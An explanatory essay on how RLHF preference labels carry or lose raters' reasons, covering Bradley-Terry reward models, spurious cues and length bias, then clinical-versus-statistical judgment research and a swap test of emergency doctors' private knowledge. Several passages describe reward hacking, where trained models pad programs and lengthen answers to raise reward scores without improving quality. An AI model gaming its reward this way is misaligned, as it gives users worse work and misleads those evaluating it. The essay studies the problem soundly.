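# Can human feedback convey considerations that its format cannot express?

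## How a label can carry a reason it does not state

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula or check with a program, such as clarity or a kind tone. The people who judge the outputs are called raters. The feedback format is the set of answers they may give, such as A or B, thumbs up or down, or a score from 1 to 5. Each recorded answer is a label.

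A rater may have good reasons for choosing one response over another, but the label records only the choice. Some of those reasons still shape the trained system, while others are lost or turn into something the rater never meant. What happens to a reason depends on how training turns labels into an objective.

### From a choice to an objective

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering, and the other ends vaguely with "it's basically just physics". The rater picks the one about scattering. The dataset then contains only the prompt, the two answers and the choice.

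Developers collect many such records and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model with one extra layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well raters would like that answer. During the next stage, optimisation, the language model being trained writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. A simpler variant generates ten to thirty answers per prompt and trains on the best-scoring ones. The raters play no part in this stage. The learned objective, meaning whatever training in effect pushes the system to maximise, is now the reward model's score, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people want.

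Some formats let raters record more than a choice between A and B. Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that even these ratings are reduced to a binary signal before the reward model trains on them. The chosen answer is also only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

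The formula that links scores to choices goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The left side is the probability P that a rater picks A over B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. A lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%, but the probability never reaches 100%, however large the lead. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Solving for that difference gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)), which converts a win rate into a gap between scores. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made.

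*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes this model as still underpinning modern RLHF, though Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The formula has no term for the rater's reason. Its single value, r, combines the effects of helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. Lambert discusses this in *Lecture 8* under the heading "One scalar preference, many features".

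### One label and many

A choice between two outputs conveys "at most a single bit of information" (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*). A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, in this case whether the rater preferred the first output. A rater who rejects a program because it crashes therefore gives the same label as one who rejects it because of its variable names.

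A label can carry information about a reason without stating it. A shop's receipts don't record why customers bought anything, but a year of them will show that umbrellas sell on wet days. Similarly, if raters tend to reject answers with some property, that property correlates with rejection across the dataset, and a model can learn the pattern even if nobody has named it. Even a weak pattern can be detected with enough comparisons. Suppose answers with the property lose 60% of the time. After 100 comparisons, that rate is two standard errors from an even split, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. After 1,000, it is more than six standard errors away, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

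Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for such patterns in seven feedback datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and then checked which features predicted the choice. About four features per pair recovered two thirds of what a full reward model could predict beyond guessing. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points with length held constant. One of the datasets also held raters' written explanations, which the method never used. In 60% of cases the explanation matched at least one of the features active for that pair, against 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. So bare choices do give up some of the reasons behind them, though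 far from all. (A language model judged the matches, and going by the 33%, chance alone could account for more than half of them.)

### Four conditions

A consideration, in what follows, is anything that bears on how good an output is, whether or not the format has a place for it. For a consideration to reach the learned objective, four things have to go right:

1. The rater notices it.
2. It changes the label.
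3. The reward model's inputs contain some trace of it.
4. The reward model ties the change in the labels to the right cause.

Raters can find it hard to notice faults, for example in computer code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people misjudged whether code was correct when they had not run it. To address this, the paper introduces a voting site that runs both programs in front of the rater. A fault that raters cannot see, like the simulated robot's failed grasp discussed later, does not affect the label.

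A rater can also notice a fault without changing their vote, because another consideration outweighs it or because both outputs share it. In an example from Movva and colleagues, the two answers in every pair are either both secular or both traditional, so no number of labels can measure a preference between secular and traditional. Voters on BigCodeArena can answer "both bad", but a rater who can only choose A or B has no way to mark a shared fault. Labels can still convey a consideration that does not decide every comparison, as long as it shifts the odds.

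Developers choose the reward model's inputs, normally the text of the prompt and the answer. The rater may also have run the program, looked up a source or known something about the person asking. If none of that shows in the text, the model's score can't depend on it directly. Anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model is called hidden context. A theorem discussed later, along with the merging of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, describes what a reward model learns when there is hidden context.

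A reward model can learn the wrong reason for a preference even when nothing else goes wrong. Hwang and colleagues imagine someone teaching a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by scoring redness instead of size.

They then built a version of this in simulation, with two cubes and software-generated labels that always favoured handling the larger cube. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. A reward model working from camera images correctly predicted 83% of preferences on new comparisons with the same colours, but only 17% when the researchers swapped the colours. Chance would be 50%, so the model was relying on colour. The labels contained no rater errors, and the images showed the cubes' sizes.

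Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern in human data. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers stressing environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so a general dislike of sustainability is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that these answers raised the subject where the prompt had not called for it, so the raters were probably objecting to irrelevance. A reward model fitted to the same labels could easily learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to people who had asked about it.

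Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the requirements about inputs and causes mathematically. Every feature that drives the reward must be recoverable from the text, and the features must occur in every combination, because no one can separate the effects of two features that always vary together. They tested the second requirement with an artificial rater whose preferences gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. On a test set where the two qualities tended to conflict, the reward model got 64.5% of pairs right when the qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, and 57.8% when their correlation there was 0.9.

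On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who checks a reward model against held-out data of the same kind will see almost nothing wrong. These two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew on, so the problem does not require an unusual dataset.

### Faulty programs and long programs

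In the following example, a consideration affects the labels, but the reward model learns something else from them. Raters compare computer programs by running them. They always prefer a working program to a faulty one, and choose at random if both work or both fail. The reward model receives only the programs' text. Suppose for now that it cannot detect the faults from the text, so the only useful difference between programs is their length. Faults occur in 30% of short programs and 10% of long ones, perhaps because the people or models that write longer programs take more care over unusual inputs. All else is equal.

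When a long program meets a short one, there are four possibilities:

| Long program | Short program | Share of comparisons | Long program wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | faulty | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | always |
| works | works | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | half the time |
| faulty | faulty | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | half the time |
| faulty | works | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | never |

The long program wins in 0.27 + 0.66/2 = 60% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns a Bradley–Terry gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of length, although no rater cared about length.

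The figure 0.41 is a correct prediction of what raters will choose, and a model whose only input is length cannot make a better one. It also helps with selecting working programs, up to a point. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of short and long programs, and one program in five is faulty. Picking the highest-scoring programs means picking long ones, of which only one in ten is faulty. Selecting by score cannot lower that rate further, because all long programs get the same score whether they work or not.

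But training also changes how the language model writes, and a short program is easy to lengthen by adding comments, repeating a check or defining a function that nothing calls. This padding raises a program's reward by 0.41 without fixing any fault in it. If the language model pads every short program in the pool, every program earns the top score and one in five is still faulty. The original long programs had a 10% fault rate because of the care that went into writing them, and padding adds length without that care.

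Chat models show the same thing on a larger scale. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models learning during training to write longer answers because length raises the score, whether or not the answer improves. In one experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training against a length-biased reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A corrected method achieved comparable or better gains in quality with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so most of the added text did not make the answers better.

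Removing length from the reward, though the obvious fix, would give every program in the example the same score, because length was the only channel through which information about faults reached the reward model. Real reward models have more information to use, but removing length can also make them less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models, trained on data curated against wordiness, now have the opposite bias and score short wrong answers above correct ones.

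The result changes if the reward model can detect the fault from the program's text. The dataset also contains comparisons between two short programs and between two long ones, and in those the faulty program loses even though length doesn't distinguish the two. In 7% of the comparisons between a short and a long program, the long one is faulty and loses to a working short one. Only the fault explains all of these results. Once the model accounts for it, length predicts nothing, because the long program wins exactly half the time when both programs work or both fail. The reward gap for length therefore falls to zero, and padding a faulty program doesn't raise its reward. Repairing the program raises its reward by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, if raters make occasional mistakes and pick the working program 95% of the time.

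How much of a fault a reader can detect from the text depends on the reader as well as the text. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, many of them the versions before and after a single-purpose change on the code-sharing site GitHub. Without running any code, the largest model picked the correct program in 94% of test pairs and the more secure one in 95%. An earlier code reward model of the same size, AceCodeRM-32B, scored 74% on correctness and 50% on security. Its security score was no better than guessing, even though the flaws were in the text it read. Training on pairs that differ in one deliberate change probably helped *Themis*, because such pairs have few other differences that a model could learn instead.

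Other faults, such as a garbled web page, are hard to see until the program runs. Zhuo and colleagues measured how often AI judges agreed with their raters' votes, first with only the conversation and code, then with logs and screenshots of the running programs added. The judges were general-purpose models instructed to answer A, B or tie, with no special training on the votes. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8% with the added material, and most of the other judges improved too. Agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8% for InternVL3-78B, an open model that accepts images.

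## Twenty-nine clinicians and the linear models of their judgments

Decades before anyone trained a reward model, psychologists were fitting formulas to people's judgments and then using the formulas in place of the people. Their studies have one advantage over most work on RLHF, because the researchers could check both the person and the formula against an independent record of the truth about each case.

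Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) starts with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but seldom learns what happened afterwards. Without outcomes, nobody can build a formula that predicts them. Goldberg thought it might still be possible to improve the ratings. People get tired, bored and distracted, so the same person will rate the same case differently on different days, and this inconsistency can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula that always weighed the evidence the way the psychologist usually does might therefore be more accurate than the psychologist.

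Testing the idea required a task with known outcomes. Goldberg used records of 861 psychiatric patients that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (roughly, a loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (an older term for anxiety, obsessions and similar troubles without that loss). Each had also taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience looked at the scores and placed every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

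Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, with each score's meaning affected by the others. If they were right, a formula that only added up weighted scores should have done badly.

### Fitting a formula to a judge

For each judge, Goldberg used linear regression to find 11 weights, one per score, that minimised the squared gaps between the weighted sum of the scores and the judge's ratings. The regression did not use the true diagnoses. If a judge gave higher ratings to patients with a high score on some scale, that scale got a positive weight, whether or not the judge was right about it. The resulting linear model of the judge predicts the judge's ratings, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices.

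A model can predict someone's ratings well without describing how they arrived at them. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticises this whole line of research for modelling how accurate people are instead of how they think.

Goldberg used the diagnoses only after fitting the models. He measured the validity of each set of ratings by its correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The average judge scored .28 and the average model .31. In 25 of the 29 pairs (86%), the model was more accurate than its judge. The gains were small, at most .07, but no judge was more accurate than the corresponding model by more than about .01.

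The advantage also held for patients who were not used to fit the models. When Goldberg fitted each model to half the patients and compared it with the judge on the other half, the model did better 86% of the time. The figure was 72% when he fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients.

### The lens model equation

A formula can learn everything it has from a person and then outperform that person, and an equation from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik shows how. Brunswik pictured people as seeing the world through a lens of imperfect cues, which here means recorded information such as test scores. In an example from the Brunswik Society (2025), ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. Their estimates had a median correlation of .47 with the patients' tested IQs. The cues are between the truth and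 the judgment, and a researcher can try to predict either one from them.

Let Y_e be the truth and Y_s the judgment (the letters stand for environment and subject), both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Fit a linear model to each, using the same cues. Each then splits into a part that the cues predict, marked with a hat, and a residual:

Y_e = Ŷ_e + ε_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + ε_s

After the rescaling, the correlation between truth and judgment is the average of their product. Multiplying out the two sums gives four products. Regression residuals are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of cues, so the products that mix a prediction with a residual average to zero. The correlation is therefore the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two residuals.

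A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviations of the predictions are R_e and R_s, which are also the correlations of the predictions with the truth and with the judgments. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). Writing G for the correlation between the predictions and C for the correlation between the residuals gives the lens model equation, in the form that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

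r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is the judge's validity. Replacing the judge with the linear model sets R_s to 1 and removes the residual, so the model's validity is G·R_e.

Goldberg worked out these quantities for the typical judge, averaging over all 29, and also for a pooled judge, whose rating of each patient was the mean of the 29 ratings:

| Quantity | Typical judge | Pooled judge |
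|---|---|---|
| G, match between the judge's model and the best linear model of the diagnosis | .68 | .72 |
| R_e, how well the scores predict the diagnosis | .46 | .46 |
| R_s, how well the scores predict the ratings | .77 | .89 |
| C, correlation between the residuals | .08 | .13 |
| Validity of the ratings | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model | .31 | .33 |

For the typical judge, G·R_e is .68 × .46 = .313, which is the model's validity. Multiplying by R_s reduces it to .241. The residuals add .08 × .888 × .638 = .045, for a total of .286. Goldberg's figure is .28, and the small gap comes from rounding and from averaging each quantity over the judges separately. Replacing the judge with the model gains .072 from steadiness and loses .045 of valid judgment, a net gain of .027.

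The residual accounts for 41% of the variance in the typical judge's ratings, but its correlation with the diagnosis is only C·√(1 − R_e²), or .07, so it is almost entirely noise. Weighting the model and the residual optimally would have given a validity of √(.313² + .071²) = .32, barely above that of the model alone. The typical judge did know something the model missed, but gave it far more weight in the ratings than its accuracy warranted.

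Pooling the judges' ratings tends to cancel their individual errors while preserving whatever they have in common. R_s rises to .89, leaving less noise for a model to remove, and C rises to .13. Fitting a linear model to the pooled ratings gains .036 from steadiness but loses .052 of valid judgment, so the pooled judge, at .35, did better than its own model, at .33. Together, the 29 clinicians had conveyed something about the patients that no weighted sum of the scores could express, even though they gave only numbers on an 11-step scale.

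The effect was much larger in one of the seven groups of patients. In that group of 181, the pooled ratings had a validity of .26, compared with .15 for the model of those ratings, and C was .33, more than four standard errors from zero. In the smallest group, of 42 patients, C was −.28, so the clinicians' departures from the model lowered the validity of their ratings, but with so few patients this could easily be due to chance.

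Averaging can't remove mistakes that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what some piece of information is worth, a model of the judges will reproduce them. A comparison with a formula built from known diagnoses shows the size of the problem. The formula, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached a validity of .44, while the best of the 29 judges reached .39.

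### What C can and cannot measure

In this literature, C comes closest to measuring what a judge conveys beyond a linear model. It is positive when the judge rates a patient higher than the model would and the truth also lies above what the cues predict. But Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) point out in *Determinants of linear judgment* that this can happen either because the judge uses the recorded cues in a nonlinear way or because the judge uses a cue that the researchers left out.

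Two clinicians could produce exactly the same C for different reasons. One might take a high depression score seriously only when a certain other score is low. Everything this clinician relies on is in the record, so a more flexible formula could learn the rule. The other might have met the patient and noticed slurred speech. This is private information, something the judge knows about a case but the model is not given, and no formula restricted to the test scores can recover all of it.

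Goldberg's design removes the ambiguity, because his clinicians saw only the 11 scores that the models used. Any valid signal in their residuals must therefore have come from patterns among those scores. For the same reason, his study can't show what happens to a consideration that is missing from the record.

A study of bank lending shows how easy it is to mistake one source for the other. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their linear models 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. But many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. Much of the officers' apparent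 extra knowledge was information in the five ratios that the original models missed because it was nonlinear.

Reward models are large neural networks, so they can learn curves and combinations that a weighted sum cannot. In principle, they could learn the clinician's rule about two scores, but the slurred speech would still be missing from their input.

C also tends to understate private information. If patients with slurred speech usually have a high score on some scale, the judge's ratings will rise with that scale, and the regression will give it extra weight. In the earlier example, the length of a program absorbed information about its faults in the same way. Only the part of the private information unrelated to the recorded cues can show up in C.

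The best evidence on unrecorded cues comes from Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The average C was .05. It was .03 in the 211 tasks where the experimenters supplied the cue values, and .13 in the 40 where judges had to work out the values themselves and often decide what to look for. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference to mean that judges in the second group relied on information the investigators had left out of their models. The models' average advantage over the judges in validity was also smaller in that group, at .05 compared with .10. For experts, C was .17 and the models' advantage was .01, while for novices the figures were .03 and .11.

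Many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. Laboratory experiments usually supply the cues, so the .03 probably reflects some of these assumed zeros and somewhat exaggerates the contrast with .13. The tasks also differed in many other ways. All these figures come from the 2007 working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different collection of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ.

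Other researchers have treated C as a nuisance. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) cite an average C of .08, call it quite small and leave C out of their analysis. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the better predictor, but it excludes the part of the judgment that a linear model fails to capture.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with linear models of their judgments in 35 studies where the judges got no feedback on their accuracy. The models had higher validity in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average lead of .07. The lead was .03 over experts and .12 over novices, which would fit the idea that experts have useful knowledge that their models miss. But the 95% interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, and when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected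 a largely overlapping set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, the order reversed, with leads of .22 over experts and .17 over novices. It is still unclear whether a linear model loses more of an expert's judgment than of a novice's.

### Random and equal weights

Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested whether a judge's linear model predicts well because the judge knows how much each cue matters. For each of five tasks, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that each cue counted in the sensible direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the truth.

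| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of an ellipse, from its size, shape and greyness | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

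On average, random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every task. This is because weighted sums of the same cues tend to be similar as long as the signs of the weights agree. For two uncorrelated cues X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80, even though each gives double weight to a different cue.

So the average linear model mainly captured the direction in which its judge thought each cue pointed, and Goldberg's clinicians could have written those directions down instead of rating 861 patients. That can't be true of every judge, though, because the validities of Goldberg's 29 models ranged from .16 to .43. All the models used the same scores with perfect consistency, so only their weights can explain the difference, and the worst judges may well have had some of the directions wrong.

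Dawes concludes, partly from doctors' codings of biopsies, that people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated the true value by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products, so the effect of each property depended on the others. People who practised with feedback reached .84, but simply adding the properties reached .97. A linear formula can therefore beat a judge even when the judge is right that the cues interact.

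In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) repeated the comparison with hiring decisions. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs in three samples from two companies. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The overall ratings correlated with supervisors' ratings of job performance at .17, .16 and .13 in the three samples. Adding up the seven ratings gave correlations of .19, .33 and .22.

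To isolate the effect of inconsistency, Yu and Kuncel used random positive weights in two ways. When they applied one set of random weights to all the candidates in a sample, the average correlations were .18, .34 and .24. Across 10,000 repetitions, these weights beat the experts 77% of the time in one sample and every time in the other two. When they drew new weights for each candidate, the correlations fell to .09, .16 and .12, and the experts did little better than that in two of the three samples.

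Unlike Goldberg's clinicians, these assessors may have had private information, because they could have seen résumés and detailed test results or met the candidates. If so, it did not make up for their inconsistency. Yu and Kuncel suggest that decisive warning signs are too rare to offset everyday errors, and that people also see such signs where there are none. Each assessor had rated too few candidates for the data to show how individual assessors differed. Nor can any study of this kind credit an assessor for spotting a warning sign that led a company to turn someone away, because the company never finds out how that person would have performed.

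### Does averaging decide the contest?

Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* started this debate, and later evidence has mostly supported it. In one meta-analysis of 136 comparisons, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46%, clinicians in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, accepts these results but calls the contest "a rigged game". In his view, defining the better method as the one with the better average decides the contest in the formula's favor, even though a clinician may spot exceptional cases, such as the regular filmgoer who will stay at home tonight because of a broken leg.

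Recht's proof starts by grouping people whose recorded data are identical. Under Meehl's rules, everyone in a group must receive the same prediction, p. Suppose that a share q of the group turns out to have the outcome in question. If S(p, 1) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome occurs and S(p, 0) the penalty when it doesn't, the group's average penalty is

q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

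The rate q is the only information about the individuals here, so the best prediction depends on q alone. If the penalty is the squared error, the best p is q. A clinician can do no better than this, and a statistical rule fitted to past cases already estimates q.

The proof is correct, but the clinician is limited by the rule that people with the same record must get the same prediction, not by the averaging. That rule excludes private information. Without the rule, a clinician can have a lower average error than a formula. Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain record relapse, and a formula gives each of them a probability of .30. Its average squared error is .3 × .7 = .210. A clinician notices a sign that is not in the record. One in a hundred of these patients has the sign, and those who have it always relapse. By predicting 1 for those patients and .293 for the others, the clinician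 lowers the average error to .205.

But the margin is thin. If the clinician's other predictions are off by seven percentage points in either direction, that adds about .005 to the average squared error and cancels nearly all of the gain. Recht is partly right. An average values an insight in proportion to how often it applies, so perfect knowledge of a rare sign can count for no more than slightly more consistent predictions in ordinary cases. If missing one of those relapses would be a catastrophe, squared error is the wrong penalty. Karelaia and Hogarth raise a similar concern about their own field, since its correlations implicitly treat errors in both directions alike and may not suit real decisions. A heavier penalty for the catastrophic error would fix this, and the result would still be an average. When critics appealed to unstated costs, Dawes answered that they should name the costs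 that would reverse the result.

The proof also doesn't explain Goldberg's results. It concerns rules that estimate how often outcomes occur, whereas his models were fitted to clinicians' judgments, without outcome data, and still outperformed those clinicians. Dawes's random weights didn't estimate anything. Consistency explains these results better, and judges could outperform their models when consistency was not the issue. The clinicians' pooled judgments were more accurate than the model of those judgments, as measured by an ordinary correlation over all 861 patients.

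Meehl had proposed a fairer way to test the clinician's exceptions. He wrote that when a clinician says a patient is different, we should count how often the clinician is right in such cases. This is also an average, but it covers only the exceptions, so hundreds of routine cases can't obscure the result. The test requires someone to record when the judge is making an exception, and an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic provides no way to do that.

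## Emergency doctors who know more than the risk score

Meehl's best-known example of an exception is the filmgoer with a broken leg. A formula predicts from the man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been. Broken legs are so rare that nobody would have thought to include them in the formula, but anyone who sees the plaster cast can tell that he is unlikely to go.

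Dawes, Faust and Meehl himself answered this argument in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), saying that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions like the broken leg. Overruling a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases where they do it. If a formula is right in 80% of cases, overruling it at random is right in 20% of them, so the clinician needs evidence strong enough to raise that 20% above 50%. A bad feeling about a patient usually isn't strong enough, though a broken leg is.

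The reply concerns how accurate the overrides are overall. A clinician could notice every real broken leg and still be less accurate than the formula because of the imagined ones. Researchers therefore need a test other than comparing accuracy to find out whether decisions contain information that the formula lacks.

### Swapping decisions between matched patients

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether doctors know something relevant that the record leaves out. The test considers pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical, where the doctor admitted one to hospital and sent the other home. If the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the record, the choice of which patient to admit is unrelated to which of them turns out to be seriously ill. Swapping the two decisions should therefore make the doctor look better about as often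 as worse.

In symbols, the hypothesis under test is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the doctor's decision and X the recorded features. It means that for patients with the same record, the decision carries no further information about the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions.
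3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find the share of these swapped datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, settling ties by a coin toss.

That share is, in effect, the p-value. If it is tiny, the doctors' decisions fit the outcomes better than we would expect by chance among patients whose records look the same.

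The four pairs below are invented. Within each pair, the two patients have the same record.

| Invented pair | One patient | The other patient | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | admitted, needed treatment | sent home, stayed well | two more errors |
| B | admitted, needed treatment | admitted, stayed well | none |
| C | admitted, stayed well | sent home, stayed well | none |
| D | admitted, stayed well | sent home, came back bleeding | two fewer errors |

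Only pairs like A and D affect the result, because a swap changes the number of errors only when both the decisions and the outcomes differ. In those pairs, a swap either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on which mistake is worse.

The smallest run in the study shows how the p-value is calculated. Among 100 real pairs, five were like A, one was like D, and the other 94 made no difference. If the doctors knew nothing extra, each of the six was equally likely to come out like A or like D. A swapped dataset has fewer errors than the real one only if all six come out like A, a 1 in 64 chance. It ties if exactly five do, a 6 in 64 chance. Counting half the ties gives 4 in 64, or 6.3%, and the study's 1,000 simulated datasets gave 6.1%.

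### 3,617 patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard checklist for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up points, to a maximum of 23, for signs such as low blood pressure, a fast pulse, fainting and a low level of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). Guidelines consider patients who score 0 or 1 safe to send home. The score leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse and which a doctor can learn about by asking.

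The study treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with more bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the doctors with simple rules for admitting everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among patients with a bad outcome | Sent home, among the rest |
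|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were cautious and rarely sent home anyone in danger. A rule that admits only patients who score above 2 is nearly as safe and spares many more people an unnecessary stay. Based on these figures alone, a hospital might reasonably use the score to decide whom to admit.

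Simple cut-offs on the risk score made more accurate decisions than the doctors did, but the swap test showed that the doctors could distinguish between patients the score could not. Among 1,000 pairs with identical features, 42 were like pair A and only 2 were like pair D. If each of those 44 pairs had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided in the doctors' favour would occur about six times in a hundred billion. With all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of them imperfect matches, the count was 66 to 4.

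The test also avoids an ambiguity in C, the correlation between residuals in the clinician studies. C can be positive merely because a judge combines the recorded cues nonlinearly. Any formula, however flexible, gives the same prediction for two patients with identical inputs, so whatever separated the 42 admitted patients from their partners was missing from the nine features.

The extra information the doctors used may have been in the hospital's computers. The patients in each pair matched on the score's inputs, which sort measurements such as haemoglobin into a few bands. Two patients in the same band can have noticeably different blood tests, and the doctor sees the exact results. Some of the apparent intuition may have come from these results, which an algorithm with the full record could use too.

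A more serious problem is that admission can affect the recorded outcome. Only admitted patients can receive an urgent procedure in hospital, which the study counts as a bad outcome. Someone with the same bleed who was sent home might have recovered without the procedure, and the study would then record no bad outcome. This could produce pairs like A even if the doctor had no special knowledge. From the figures above, about 48% of admitted patients had a bad outcome, compared with about 3% of those sent home, and counting similar patients differently may explain part of that gap.

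Alur and colleagues' partial answer is that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure. They also counted patients who came back, though not those who went to a different hospital system. But specialists could treat only the patients emergency doctors had admitted, and the paper acknowledges that the test does not account for decisions that change outcomes. Luck can't plausibly explain a count of 42 to 2, but it is less certain how much of that count reflects the doctors' knowledge.

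A negative result would be even harder to interpret. Because these doctors admitted most people, only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could affect the result. A smaller hospital might have only three or four such pairs, too few to learn anything from, however perceptive its doctors were. Close matches would also become scarce if the records had dozens of features instead of nine.

### College advisers and their notes

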